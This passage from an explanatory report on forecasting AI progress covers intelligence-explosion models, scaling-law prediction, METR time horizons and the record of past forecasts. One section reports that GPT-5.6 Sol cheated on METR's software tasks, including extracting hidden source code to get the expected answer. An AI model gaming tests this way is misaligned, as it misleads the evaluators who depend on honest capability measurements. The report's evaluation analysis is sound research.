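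The calibration divides each kind of progress by the growth of research staff, and both ratios must exceed 1. Output per chip grew about 2.5× a year and staff about 2.4×, which gives a ratio of 1.07 for efficiency (95% range 0.45 to 2.52). The ratio for the range of tasks is 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). Both conditions held in 49% of simulated cases. According to the paper, this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the simulations only combine plausible values for uncertain inputs.

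The capability estimate is also less direct than the efficiency estimate. No one has published a full list of AI research tasks, so the calculation uses a task's length alone to determine whether AI can do it. By this estimate, each doubling of METR's time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The estimate seems optimistic, because a short decision about which experiment to run may be harder to automate than a long programming task.

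Both conditions also assume that experiments don't run short of compute, while Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is the only input to research, which is the main reason the models disagree. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider the evidence mixed. Small experiments sometimes predict what will work at large scale, and researchers may learn to make better predictions from them. But if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software progress alone can't cause an explosion.

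For full automation with no such bottleneck, Chan and colleagues cite estimates of λ/β between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If the ratio stayed in that range, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. Other estimates fall below 1, including 0.83 for computer chess and the 0.95 that Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI when research combines staff and compute. Because the estimates include both fading and explosive growth, they don't support a confident forecast.

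### Growing compute and faster research together

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a model in which compute grows while AI also speeds up research:

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

F is a capability index that runs from 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. K is total compute, x is the share used for research, and φ is research productivity. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that φ rises tenfold as F goes from 0 to 1. When ε is 0.5, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace.

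Gan sets the starting pace so that the whole transition takes 18 months, a figure taken from an AI Futures Project scenario. The index takes about 15 months to reach its halfway point and only 3 more to finish. Solving the same equation without one or both kinds of growth shows how they interact.

| | Research productivity stays constant | Research productivity rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Compute stays constant | 81 months | 32 months |
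| Compute doubles every six months | 30 months | 18 months |

Either kind of growth alone reduces the time by more than half, and both together reduce it further. Faster research saves 12 months when compute is growing, compared with 49 months when compute is constant. The saving is smaller with growing compute partly because a quicker transition leaves less time for new chips to arrive. These durations depend on Gan's assumed values, so they illustrate how the two processes combine but don't predict dates.

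Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the speed of progress from whether it amplifies itself. His test is a ratio:

χ × a / σ

Here a is how much a gain in capability raises later research productivity, and χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and use in the next system. The denominator σ measures how quickly further progress gets harder. Gains grow from one development cycle to the next if the ratio is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. In the basic version of this model, adding compute speeds up progress without changing the ratio. A rapid rise in benchmark scores therefore doesn't show that AI is driving its own improvement.

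### What Anthropic's figures imply

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on AI's role in research. According to Chan and colleagues, AI did 1% of the company's research and development under only broad human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories and weighted them by staff time, but it hasn't published the list or the individual ratings, so outsiders can't check the result.

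Anthropic has nevertheless found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. The two findings are compatible. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, projects would finish about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the pace, AI would have to do half the work instantly.

Even a fourfold increase in researchers' productivity may not double progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing models. In a standard economic model where that share measures how much labour contributes, quadrupling researchers' productivity multiplies research output by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. Most of the remaining contribution comes from compute.

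AI could also speed up one part of development dramatically, after which the parts it can't improve would limit further progress. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, making one of them nearly free only halves the total. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls such temporary accelerations growth spurts, and predicts that they will occur first where results are easy to check. Optimising code is easier to check than designing a new kind of model, so a rapid gain in coding efficiency may not extend to other research.

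Further automation could still raise the overall pace, since AI's share of Anthropic's research rose quickly in 2026. Chan and colleagues think productivity gains are probably approaching the level needed for an intelligence explosion. Several of them work at AI companies, including Jakub Pachocki at OpenAI and Jack Clark at Anthropic, so they know the work unusually well but also have a stake in how people see it.

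### Whether learning from users compounds

A company that retrains an assistant on its users' conversations also has a feedback loop, but repeating a process doesn't guarantee exponential growth. Live trials have measured the gains from individual updates, but not how those gains change over many cycles. In a hypothetical example, a company retrains its assistant weekly, and the first update improves some measure of quality by 2%. Each later update could add another 2%, or each gain could be one tenth smaller than the last.

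| Updates | Total improvement with constant gains | Total improvement with shrinking gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 13 | 29% | 16% |
| 26 | 67% | 20% |
| 52 | 180% | 22% |

After three months, the difference between constant and shrinking percentage gains is modest, and a few noisy A/B tests could easily miss it. After a year, quality has nearly tripled with constant gains and has almost stopped rising with shrinking ones. Constant percentage gains produce exponential growth. Faster growth would require each update to bring a larger percentage gain than the last.

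If an assistant's gains shrink with each update, shorter cycles only make it reach its plateau sooner. At Composer's pace of about one update every five hours, the 52 updates in the table would take about 11 days.

Gains may also level off because old feedback loses its value. Suppose each update adds 2 percentage points of improvement, but between updates, changes in what users ask for erase a tenth of the accumulated improvement. Once the total reaches 20 points, each update only replaces the 2 points lost, so retraining maintains the product without improving it. Meta's reward models lost accuracy on newer conversations within a month or two, which makes some loss of this kind plausible.

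Learning from users can sustain its own growth only if each improvement in the assistant attracts enough new feedback to produce another equally large improvement. Suppose doubling the number of conversations improved quality by 5%. Each 1% gain in quality would then have to bring in about 14% more conversations, all as informative as the earlier ones. An assistant that already has around a billion users would struggle to meet this requirement because it can't keep multiplying its audience. New kinds of tasks could provide new feedback from existing users, but only if the assistant first becomes good enough at those tasks for people to try using it for them.

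## Tests of whether capabilities can be predicted from compute

Most growth models assume that a given increase in compute produces a known gain in capability. Researchers can check this by training small AI models, using them to forecast how a much larger one will perform, and comparing the forecast with the result. They have forecast a model's average error in predicting text very accurately. Their record is mixed when forecasting whether a model will succeed at a given task, which users care about more.

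The clearest success in predicting average error comes from Delphi, a series of open language models that one team trained with a single recipe, using 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description of one of the models, reports that the team registered a forecast of the largest model's final loss in advance. The forecast came within 0.2% of the actual loss and took 300 times less compute than the training run. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, 15% more compute would have lowered Chinchilla's loss by about the same percentage.

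The accuracy of a forecast depends heavily on the method of extrapolation. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several methods on seven of the larger Delphi runs. The Delphi team's forecasts were off by 0.018 on average, while an ordinary Chinchilla formula fitted to the smaller runs was off by 0.149, about eight times as much.

Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss may be a poor guide to how it compares with its rivals. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on ordinary web text. The correlation with the models' rankings on six hard tests was only 0.36, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Loss is a better guide when the training data stay the same. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data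 to the same loss have similar capabilities, even if they differ in size or design. Even then, predicting a model's capabilities requires working out which capabilities go with a given loss.

### Sudden jumps

In 2022 Wei and colleagues described abilities that small language models seemed to lack entirely and larger ones had. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that they called an ability *emergent* if extrapolating from smaller models would not have predicted it. One example was modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of remainders, where accuracy suddenly began to rise once training compute passed 10^22 FLOP, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) lists word unscrambling and answering questions in Persian as other examples, and mentions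 Ganguli and colleagues' concern that dangerous abilities might also appear without warning.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring might create the jumps. Accuracy, for example, gives no credit for an answer that is almost right. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that such measures can jump even while the probability a model assigns to the right tokens improves smoothly.

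Suppose a problem takes ten steps and any mistake makes the answer wrong. If a model gets each step right with the same independent probability p, its chance of solving the problem is p^10.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |

A model that gets each step right with probability 0.50 solves about one ten-step problem in a thousand, so it would probably score zero on a test of a hundred problems. Halving the error rate per step twice, from 20% to 5%, raises the score from 11% to 60%. Similarly, the Delphi models' accuracy stays near chance below about 10^21 FLOP, although the underlying probabilities improve smoothly.

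The reply explains how a score can jump without any sudden change inside the model. It also gives forecasters a smooth measure to track while the score is still near zero. But the jump matters to users, because a program with one fatal mistake in ten steps doesn't work. Real steps also differ in difficulty and depend on one another, so a forecaster who can predict the smooth measure still has to estimate how it translates into a score.

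Some jumps do seem to happen inside the model. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examines models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, each size trained ten times from different random starting values. Some abilities appeared abruptly during training, when the model learned which earlier parts of the text to use for the task. The paper also cites evidence that models of the same size may either solve a task reliably or fail completely, depending on their starting values. Larger models are more likely to succeed.

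If 30% of training runs produced a model that solved a task, the average score would be about 30%, but each model would score close to 0% or 100%. The average could rise smoothly with scale and still poorly predict the result for a company that trains its largest model only once.

### Forecasting large models from small ones

In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI described an early success in predicting task performance. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI fitted a power law to models trained with a thousand times less compute and used it to forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. OpenAI forecast the average logarithm of the pass rate. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%, so even rare successes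 by small models help to establish a trend. Performance on individual problems was less regular and sometimes got worse as compute increased.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, argued that predictable improvement is the exception. They re-examined published results on 46 tasks and found predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the others, larger models did worse, or scores rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. The trend also depended on details of the experiment. Results on Commonsense QA, a multiple-choice test, followed a clean trend in one set of experiments and an irregular one in another that offered fewer answer choices.

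The 39% counts only tasks that fit one simple kind of curve. S-shaped rises counted as failures because they are hard to extrapolate, though they may still be predictable. Poor experiments may also explain some of the irregularity. Lourie and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and varied training settings such as the learning rate. They found no reliable scaling law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, but they found an accurate one with 256. Larger models were less sensitive to these settings, so poor tuning mainly distorts the small runs that forecasters depend on. Even with good tuning, small errors in the fit grew when the researchers extrapolated the loss.

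Krajewski and colleagues, who work at Apple, forecast accuracy directly from training compute. With Q for accuracy and C for compute, their law is

−ln Q = A / C^α

where A and α are constants for each test. For multiple-choice tests, they first adjust Q for guessing. Each time compute grows enough to halve the right-hand side, Q rises to its own square root. A score of 0.4% becomes 6%, then 25%, 50%, 71% and 84%, with compute multiplying by the same factor each time. This smooth law could easily look like a sudden jump to someone who tested only a few models.

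An older approach first predicts a model's loss on the task and then converts the loss into accuracy. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) used it in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* to forecast the accuracy of models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and were off by an average of 6.9 percentage points on four of the noisier tasks. Krajewski's team found that predicting accuracy directly gave better forecasts, because errors in the two stages compound. But they left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, so their method needs small models that can already do some of the task.

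van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get around this by giving small models help. In one version, the prompt contains part of a worked solution. In another, a stronger model that has seen the whole solution influences the choice of each token. Accuracy rises smoothly as the amount of help H increases, even for models that score almost nothing without it. Apart from adjustable upper and lower limits, their formula is

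accuracy = σ(β₁ × log C + β₂ × H + β₃)

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI. More help and more compute both raise the sum inside the brackets, so one unit of help has the same effect as raising log C by β₂/β₁. The researchers fit the formula to small models at many levels of help, then set H to zero and C to the compute of the large model.

The table compares forecasts by Krajewski's and van Adrichem's teams. The largest Delphi model scored 25.9% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems.

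| Method | Largest compute used for the fit | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues' direct law | 6 × 10^21 FLOP | 12 tests, with up to 6.7 times the compute | 2.0 points on average |
| Standard law without hints | 10^22 FLOP | GSM8K, with 10 times the compute | 12 points |
| Standard law without hints | 10^20 FLOP | GSM8K, with 1,000 times the compute | 13 points |
| Hinted law | 10^20 FLOP | GSM8K, with 1,000 times the compute | Less than 3 points |

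The average was 2.0 points, but individual tests ranged from 0.5 points on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K. The standard law did badly on Delphi because nearly all the smaller models scored between 0.5% and 2%, leaving almost no trend to extrapolate. In a more extreme case, a standard law fitted to two small Qwen2.5 models predicted that a larger model would score almost 100% on a mathematics competition, but the model scored 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

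The hinted law is the most impressive of these results, but the large model already existed when van Adrichem and colleagues tested the method, so the result wasn't a forecast made in advance. The hinted forecasts for Delphi were off by an average of 3.3 points with several training runs at most compute levels, but by 10.2 points with only the original run at each level. The method also needs reliable worked solutions, which will be harder to obtain for problems at the limit of what models can do.

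Other new methods also use more than the final score. Patel's team gives each model an expert's solution and measures how closely the model's predictions match it token by token. Combining these measures raised the correlation with test rankings from 0.36 to 0.81. In a separate experiment, the approach roughly halved the error in forecasts of accuracy at up to 18 times more compute. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on the accuracy records of many open models. Its forecasts on 66 tasks were off by 2.0 points on average, compared with 3.6 for standard S-curves.

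### Forecasting from other public models

Most people can't train a series of models, but they can look for patterns in published scores. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so *observational scaling laws* summarise a model's results on standard benchmarks as a few common factors, then estimate how success on another task depends on them. The ECI is similar but has only one factor.

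Observational scaling laws need nearly complete data. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) reports that the tables behind the original work were missing fewer than 5% of their scores. In the paper's own collection of public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, 76.7% of the scores were missing, and some benchmarks had results for only two models. The paper's own method was better at filling such gaps, but it describes observational scaling laws as the better tool for predicting a stronger model's scores from those of weaker models alone.

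Forecasting a future model also requires knowing how the factors depend on compute. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) analysed thousands of open models on six benchmarks. Three factors explained about 95% of the variation in scores, but only the first rose clearly with training compute. Compute is therefore a much better predictor of a model's general capability than of its particular strengths.

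Zhang and colleagues estimated the score that 98% of models would not exceed for each amount of pretraining compute. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and checked how many models from the next period stayed below it. On four of the six benchmarks, that share was within 2 percentage points of 98%. The boundary also held fairly well for another 2,400 models released up to March 2026, though the main exceptions were in mathematics.

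This is good evidence that the boundary was stable, but most of the periods lasted only three months. The tests between periods also covered only amounts of compute that appeared in both periods, so they don't show how well the boundary predicts the performance of larger models. Using compute reduced the average error less than one might expect, from 3.6 percentage points for a baseline that ignored it to 2.2.

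### Why assistants are harder to forecast

Mathematics broke the pattern, probably because developers changed how they trained models. Zhang and colleagues estimated the best score a model with 13 billion parameters could normally reach at the start and end of the period they studied. The estimate rose from 3% to 94% on hard mathematics problems, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test that depends more on knowledge. Some of the improvement came from extra compute, because developers now train small models on much more text. But a forecaster with only the early scores would have had little reason to expect 94% in mathematics.

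Post-training makes an assistant's capabilities harder to predict from compute. Zhang and colleagues found that pretrained models scored close to the best post-trained models on knowledge tests, but far below them on mathematics and instruction following. The Delphi models had no post-training, so their predictable losses don't show how well anyone could forecast the capabilities of an assistant built from them.

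An assistant may also include software that lets it search the web, run programs and correct its mistakes. Changing this software can alter the assistant's results without new training. The forecasting experiments above mostly tested models that answered questions without such help, and van Adrichem and colleagues leave longer tasks with tools for future work. Gathering enough data on such tasks is expensive. They estimate that one attempt by a frontier model at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattack costs $3,000 to $5,000.

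Reasoning time is another source of error. As o1's AIME scores showed, the same model can do far better when it reasons for longer, so a forecast also has to specify the inference compute. Krajewski and colleagues did this for programming problems with a formula that includes training compute and the number of attempts at each problem. On HumanEval, the formula's average error was 2.8 points for larger models or more attempts than they had used to fit it. Counting a problem as solved if any attempt works is reasonable when a program can check the results, but a user who asks for advice usually gets one answer and has no such check.

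Errors in a benchmark can mislead a forecaster. Krajewski and colleagues note that several popular tests contain ambiguous or mislabelled questions, which make a perfect score unattainable. Suppose 5% of the answers in the key are wrong and a model's correct answers to those questions count as mistakes. If the model's true error rate halves from 10% to 5%, its score rises from 85.5% to 90.3%, so the measured error falls by only a third. When the true error halves again, the measured error falls by only a quarter. A forecaster who assumed that the maximum score was 100% would think progress was slowing.

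Contamination, where a model has seen the test questions during training, instead makes a model look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues looked for it on the 2025 AIME. Only models released after the competition could have trained on its questions, so the researchers used scores on an older mathematics test to predict AIME scores for 90 models, then checked whether the later models did better than predicted. The later models did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). The result isn't clear evidence of contamination, but it doesn't rule out a modest amount.

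### How far ahead a forecast can reach

If training compute grows 5× a year, the 300-fold gap in the Delphi forecast equals about three and a half years of growth, and the 6.7-fold gap in Krajewski's tests equals a little over one year. Across gaps of this size, researchers can forecast the average error of a model trained with a fixed recipe. They can often forecast its score on a test with clear answers to within a few points, if the smaller models show measurable progress on the task.

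Companies don't keep a training recipe fixed for three and a half years, so most forecasts will fail because the methods change before the curve reaches its limit. A developer can reduce this problem by training new small models whenever it changes its methods, but outsiders usually can't because they don't know the recipe. The largest Delphi model used only about one five-thousandth of Grok 4's training compute, so these public experiments can't confirm that forecasts would be as accurate for frontier models.

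Nobody has shown a reliable way to predict from compute alone when a given ability will appear in a given model, or how well an assistant will work after its developer changes its training, tools and reasoning time together. Forecasters can try to allow for such changes by using judgement or extrapolating past progress over time.

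## The record of trend extrapolations and expert forecasts

Forecasters can extrapolate past progress without a theory of how compute produces capability. They fit a line to the logarithm of some measure and extend it. This works only if such trends stay steady, and there are decades of evidence on that from other technologies.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and dozens of industrial chemicals. They kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each one, they forecast costs from past dates by extending the average change of the previous five years, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This gave 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead.

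They treated the logarithm of a cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it moves by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock of typical size K. The shocks accumulate instead of fading. If a forecaster estimates the drift from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the typical error in the logarithm is about

K × √(τ + τ²/m)

The τ under the root comes from future shocks, and τ²/m comes from error in estimating the drift. With five years of data, the root is 1.1 for a forecast one year ahead, 2.2 for three years and 5.5 for ten. Actual errors grew at about this rate but were larger throughout, because good and bad years each tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond found no clear bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

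Their selection makes the method look better than it is, because they chose the 53 technologies by looking at each one's whole record. A forecaster in the 1970s could not have known to leave out nuclear power, whose cost went up. Experts did badly on nuclear power too. For several decades, their forecasts of US nuclear costs were about a factor of three too low.

Technologies that improve faster also improve more erratically. Across the 53 technologies, K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly fall in the logarithm of cost. A time horizon that doubles every 7 months improves by 1.19 a year on this scale, faster than any of the 53. If it followed the same rule, K would be about 0.92, and a three-year forecast from five years of data would typically be too high or too low by a factor of 7.5. The rule comes from cost data, so this is only a rough guide to the forecast's precision.

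### Levels and dates

Suppose two forecasters agree on today's time horizon, but one expects it to double every 4 months and the other every 7. Over three years, the first expects 512-fold growth (nine doublings) and the second about 35-fold (5.1 doublings), a 14-fold difference.

The two forecasters also differ on when the horizon will grow from 16 hours to 167 hours, about a working month. That takes log₂(167/16), or 3.4 doublings, which the first forecaster expects to take about 14 months and the second about 24. To reach a working year of 2,000 hours, they expect 28 and 49 months. The gap between their predicted dates grows in proportion to the number of doublings, while the gap between the levels they predict for a given date grows exponentially over time.

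Likewise, the 7.5-fold error equals about 1.7 years of progress at a 7-month doubling time. Because K rises almost in proportion to the rate of improvement, Farmer and Lafond's rule implies that dates are about as hard to forecast for technologies that improve quickly as for those that improve slowly.

Extrapolating from a variable other than time may not make forecasts much more accurate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year with forecasts in which they do so each time cumulative production doubles. In the vast majority of cases, both erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. Extrapolating AI progress from compute may likewise add little while compute grows steadily. The choice of variable matters if compute growth changes, as the delays in Whitfill and colleagues' forecasts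 illustrate.

### Intuition about exponential growth

People who continue an exponential series by intuition usually guess far too low. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend such a series to its tenth year. The correct value was about 22,000, and 90% of participants guessed less than half that.

*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* describes a simple model that fitted people's answers. If the true growth per step is a factor of e^b, people behave as if it were about e^(βb), with β usually below 0.2. If training compute grew 5× a year, even someone with a β of 0.2 would predict growth of only about 1.4× a year, or 2.6-fold over three years instead of 125-fold. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports that people do considerably better with falling series than with rising ones.

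The way a forecaster states a growth rate also affects how accurately people project it. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, researchers asked participants how far a disease would spread. When they described the growth as 26% a day, 90% of participants underestimated it, and the median answer was 15,000, compared with a correct answer of about 999,000. When they described it as doubling every three days, 67% underestimated it and the median rose to 256,000.

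Professional forecasters calculate instead of guessing, so this bias can't explain much of their record. They can still misjudge how long a trend will last.

### METR's doubling times

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon and estimated that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It also suggested that progress might have sped up in 2024. *METR Time Horizons* notes that the evidence for this came from only six models, and that the larger task suite of January 2026 strengthened it.

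| Data up to | Models included | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Since 2019 | 7 months |
| January 2026 | Since 2019 | 196 days, or 6.4 months |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days, or 4.3 months |
| January 2026 | Recent models only | About 3.5 months |
| April 2026 | Since 2019 | 188 days, or 6.2 months |
| April 2026 | Since 2023 | 129 days, or 4.2 months |

The April figures come from a chart by the writer Dror Poleg, who uses METR's fits. They came after METR's March 2026 correction, which left the doubling times almost unchanged. The largest cut in that correction was 20%, about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at the recent pace.

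One can test the original trend, a 7-month doubling, by extending it from OpenAI's o3, which METR added to its list in April 2025 with a horizon of about 110 minutes. Ten months later, that trend gives a horizon of just under 5 hours, while a 4-month doubling gives a little over 10. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, at 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for that estimate, so the 7-month forecast falls at its lower edge.

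This favours the faster rate only slightly. METR changed its tasks in between, and Lee quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". Farmer and Lafond forecast technology costs more accurately when they used longer histories, up to the 16 years they tested. A forecaster who did the same here would have kept the 7-month rate, which has so far been too slow.

### Where the suite stopped measuring

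METR considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable on its January task suite. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the 228 tasks are that long. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached that limit in spring 2026, and METR could say only that its horizon was at least 16 hours.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised another problem that June because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) gives the model's horizon under three ways of treating such attempts.

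| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Changing the scoring rule alone raises the result from 11.3 to 270 hours, which is 4.6 doublings, or about 20 months of progress at the pace since 2023. METR (2026) says the prompts in its test software can also influence how often a model cheats.

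METR has since relied more on a few hard tasks. METR (2026) used five to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 in September, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of conceptual reasoning. It has also proposed an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which a person and an AI achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, on a public competition to speed up the training of a small model. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of work for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, each allowed up to $10,000 a run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300.

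Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a new version of the time-horizon chart on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays MIT Technology Review's account of it. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse at work that requires judgement than at coding. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models have also improved at such work. A year ago METR rated them "clearly below the bar" on designing evaluations, and it now rates newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

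### Forecasts that were too fast

The forecasts below can now be checked against what happened. They are not a random sample, because people remember large misses better than small ones.

| Made in | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Growth of the largest training runs | Doubling every 3.4 months, if the trend held | Doubling every 5 to 6 months since 2020 |
| 2021 | Best score on the MATH benchmark by June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
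| 2022 | First AI gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2030 (experts), 2035 (superforecasters) | July 2025 |
| 2025 | METR's time horizon in February 2026 | About 5 hours, on the 7-month trend | About 12 hours |
| 2025 | Length of software tasks AI can do in late 2026 | Months | Roughly 9 hours at 80% success |
| 2026 | How much AI speeds up AI research this year | 1.15× to 1.3× | Progress at Anthropic about 1.9× as fast |

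In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It warned that past trends don't show how long growth will last, but many people extrapolated the trend. At that rate, compute would have grown about 300,000-fold between GPT-3 in May 2020 and Grok 4 in July 2025. The compute in the largest run actually grew about 1,700-fold, so the extrapolation was too high by a factor of about 180. In time, it was only about two years too early, since a 3.4-month doubling would have produced a 1,700-fold rise in three years instead of five.

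The early period covered by OpenAI's data included the move from a few chips to large clusters, which a developer can make only once. The series also started low and ended on an outlier, AlphaGo Zero, which made the trend look steeper than the growth that followed.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, is the best-known recent forecast of fast progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam writes that its chart of task lengths shows AI completing software tasks of several months by late 2026 and of more than a year by the end of 2027. He compares this with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, AI could complete tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his adjustments, and 9 minutes at Google. He concludes that the scenario overestimates real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

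Part of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while a specialist may be up to ten times faster, which Naam says the scenario's creators recognised. A fairer test of the scenario uses METR's scale. Naam estimates that horizons predicted from ECI scores are about 9 hours at 80% success, 33 times OpenAI's internal figure. A working month is 19 times as long as those 9 hours, a gap of a little over four doublings. If horizons double every 4 months, the scenario was at least 17 months ahead of events on task length.

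### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. On one of these, a set of competition math problems called MATH, the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 50% only in 2025. Google's Minerva reached 50.3% within the first year. It was a large language model with extra training on scientific text, and it wrote out its reasoning before answering. The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by about 10 points, and slightly overestimated progress in recognizing images altered to fool a model.

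In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that asked when an AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median forecast was 2030 among specialists and 2035 among superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved enough problems for a gold medal in July 2025. The specialists were closer, and the superforecasters' skill at forecasting elections and wars evidently did not carry over to this question.

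A more recent forecast underestimated AI's effect on AI research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to speed up research by 1.15× to 1.3× this year. METR's November review of Anthropic found much faster progress. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

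The two figures measure slightly different things, because the index also rises for reasons other than AI's help. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. If AI accounts for just over half of it, AI's contribution is about 1.45×, above Greenblatt's range. At the low end of METR's interval, the same share gives 1.25×, within his range. His forecast was probably too low, but by less than the gap between the two figures.

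Zvi calculates that the acceleration METR found is several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. That scenario was therefore also too slow in predicting how much AI would help its developers, at least at Anthropic, though it was too fast in predicting which tasks AI could complete.

### What forecasters still disagree about

Some disputes come from the choice of success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks. From March to October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Despite these gains, Naam finds that OpenAI's task horizon has grown far more slowly than METR's trend.

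Both can be right. The rough horizons below come from fitting METR's S-shaped curve through OpenAI's two figures for each month, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The agents improved much more on long tasks that they usually failed than on short ones where they should have been reliable. The curve became flatter, so its 50% point moved quickly and its 80% point hardly moved. The 80% figures are uncertain because they require extending the curve to tasks far shorter than the two groups, though October's figure agrees with Naam's 16 minutes. The 50% horizon may matter more to a researcher who checks every result, but a company that wants to leave agents unattended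 has more reason to care about the 80% horizon and, on these figures, would have to wait much longer.

Other disputes come from definitions. The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmarks can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. If so, they can't show whether capabilities are accelerating. Forecasts of when a model will first pass a particular test partly avoid this objection, because they don't depend on the distance between two scores.

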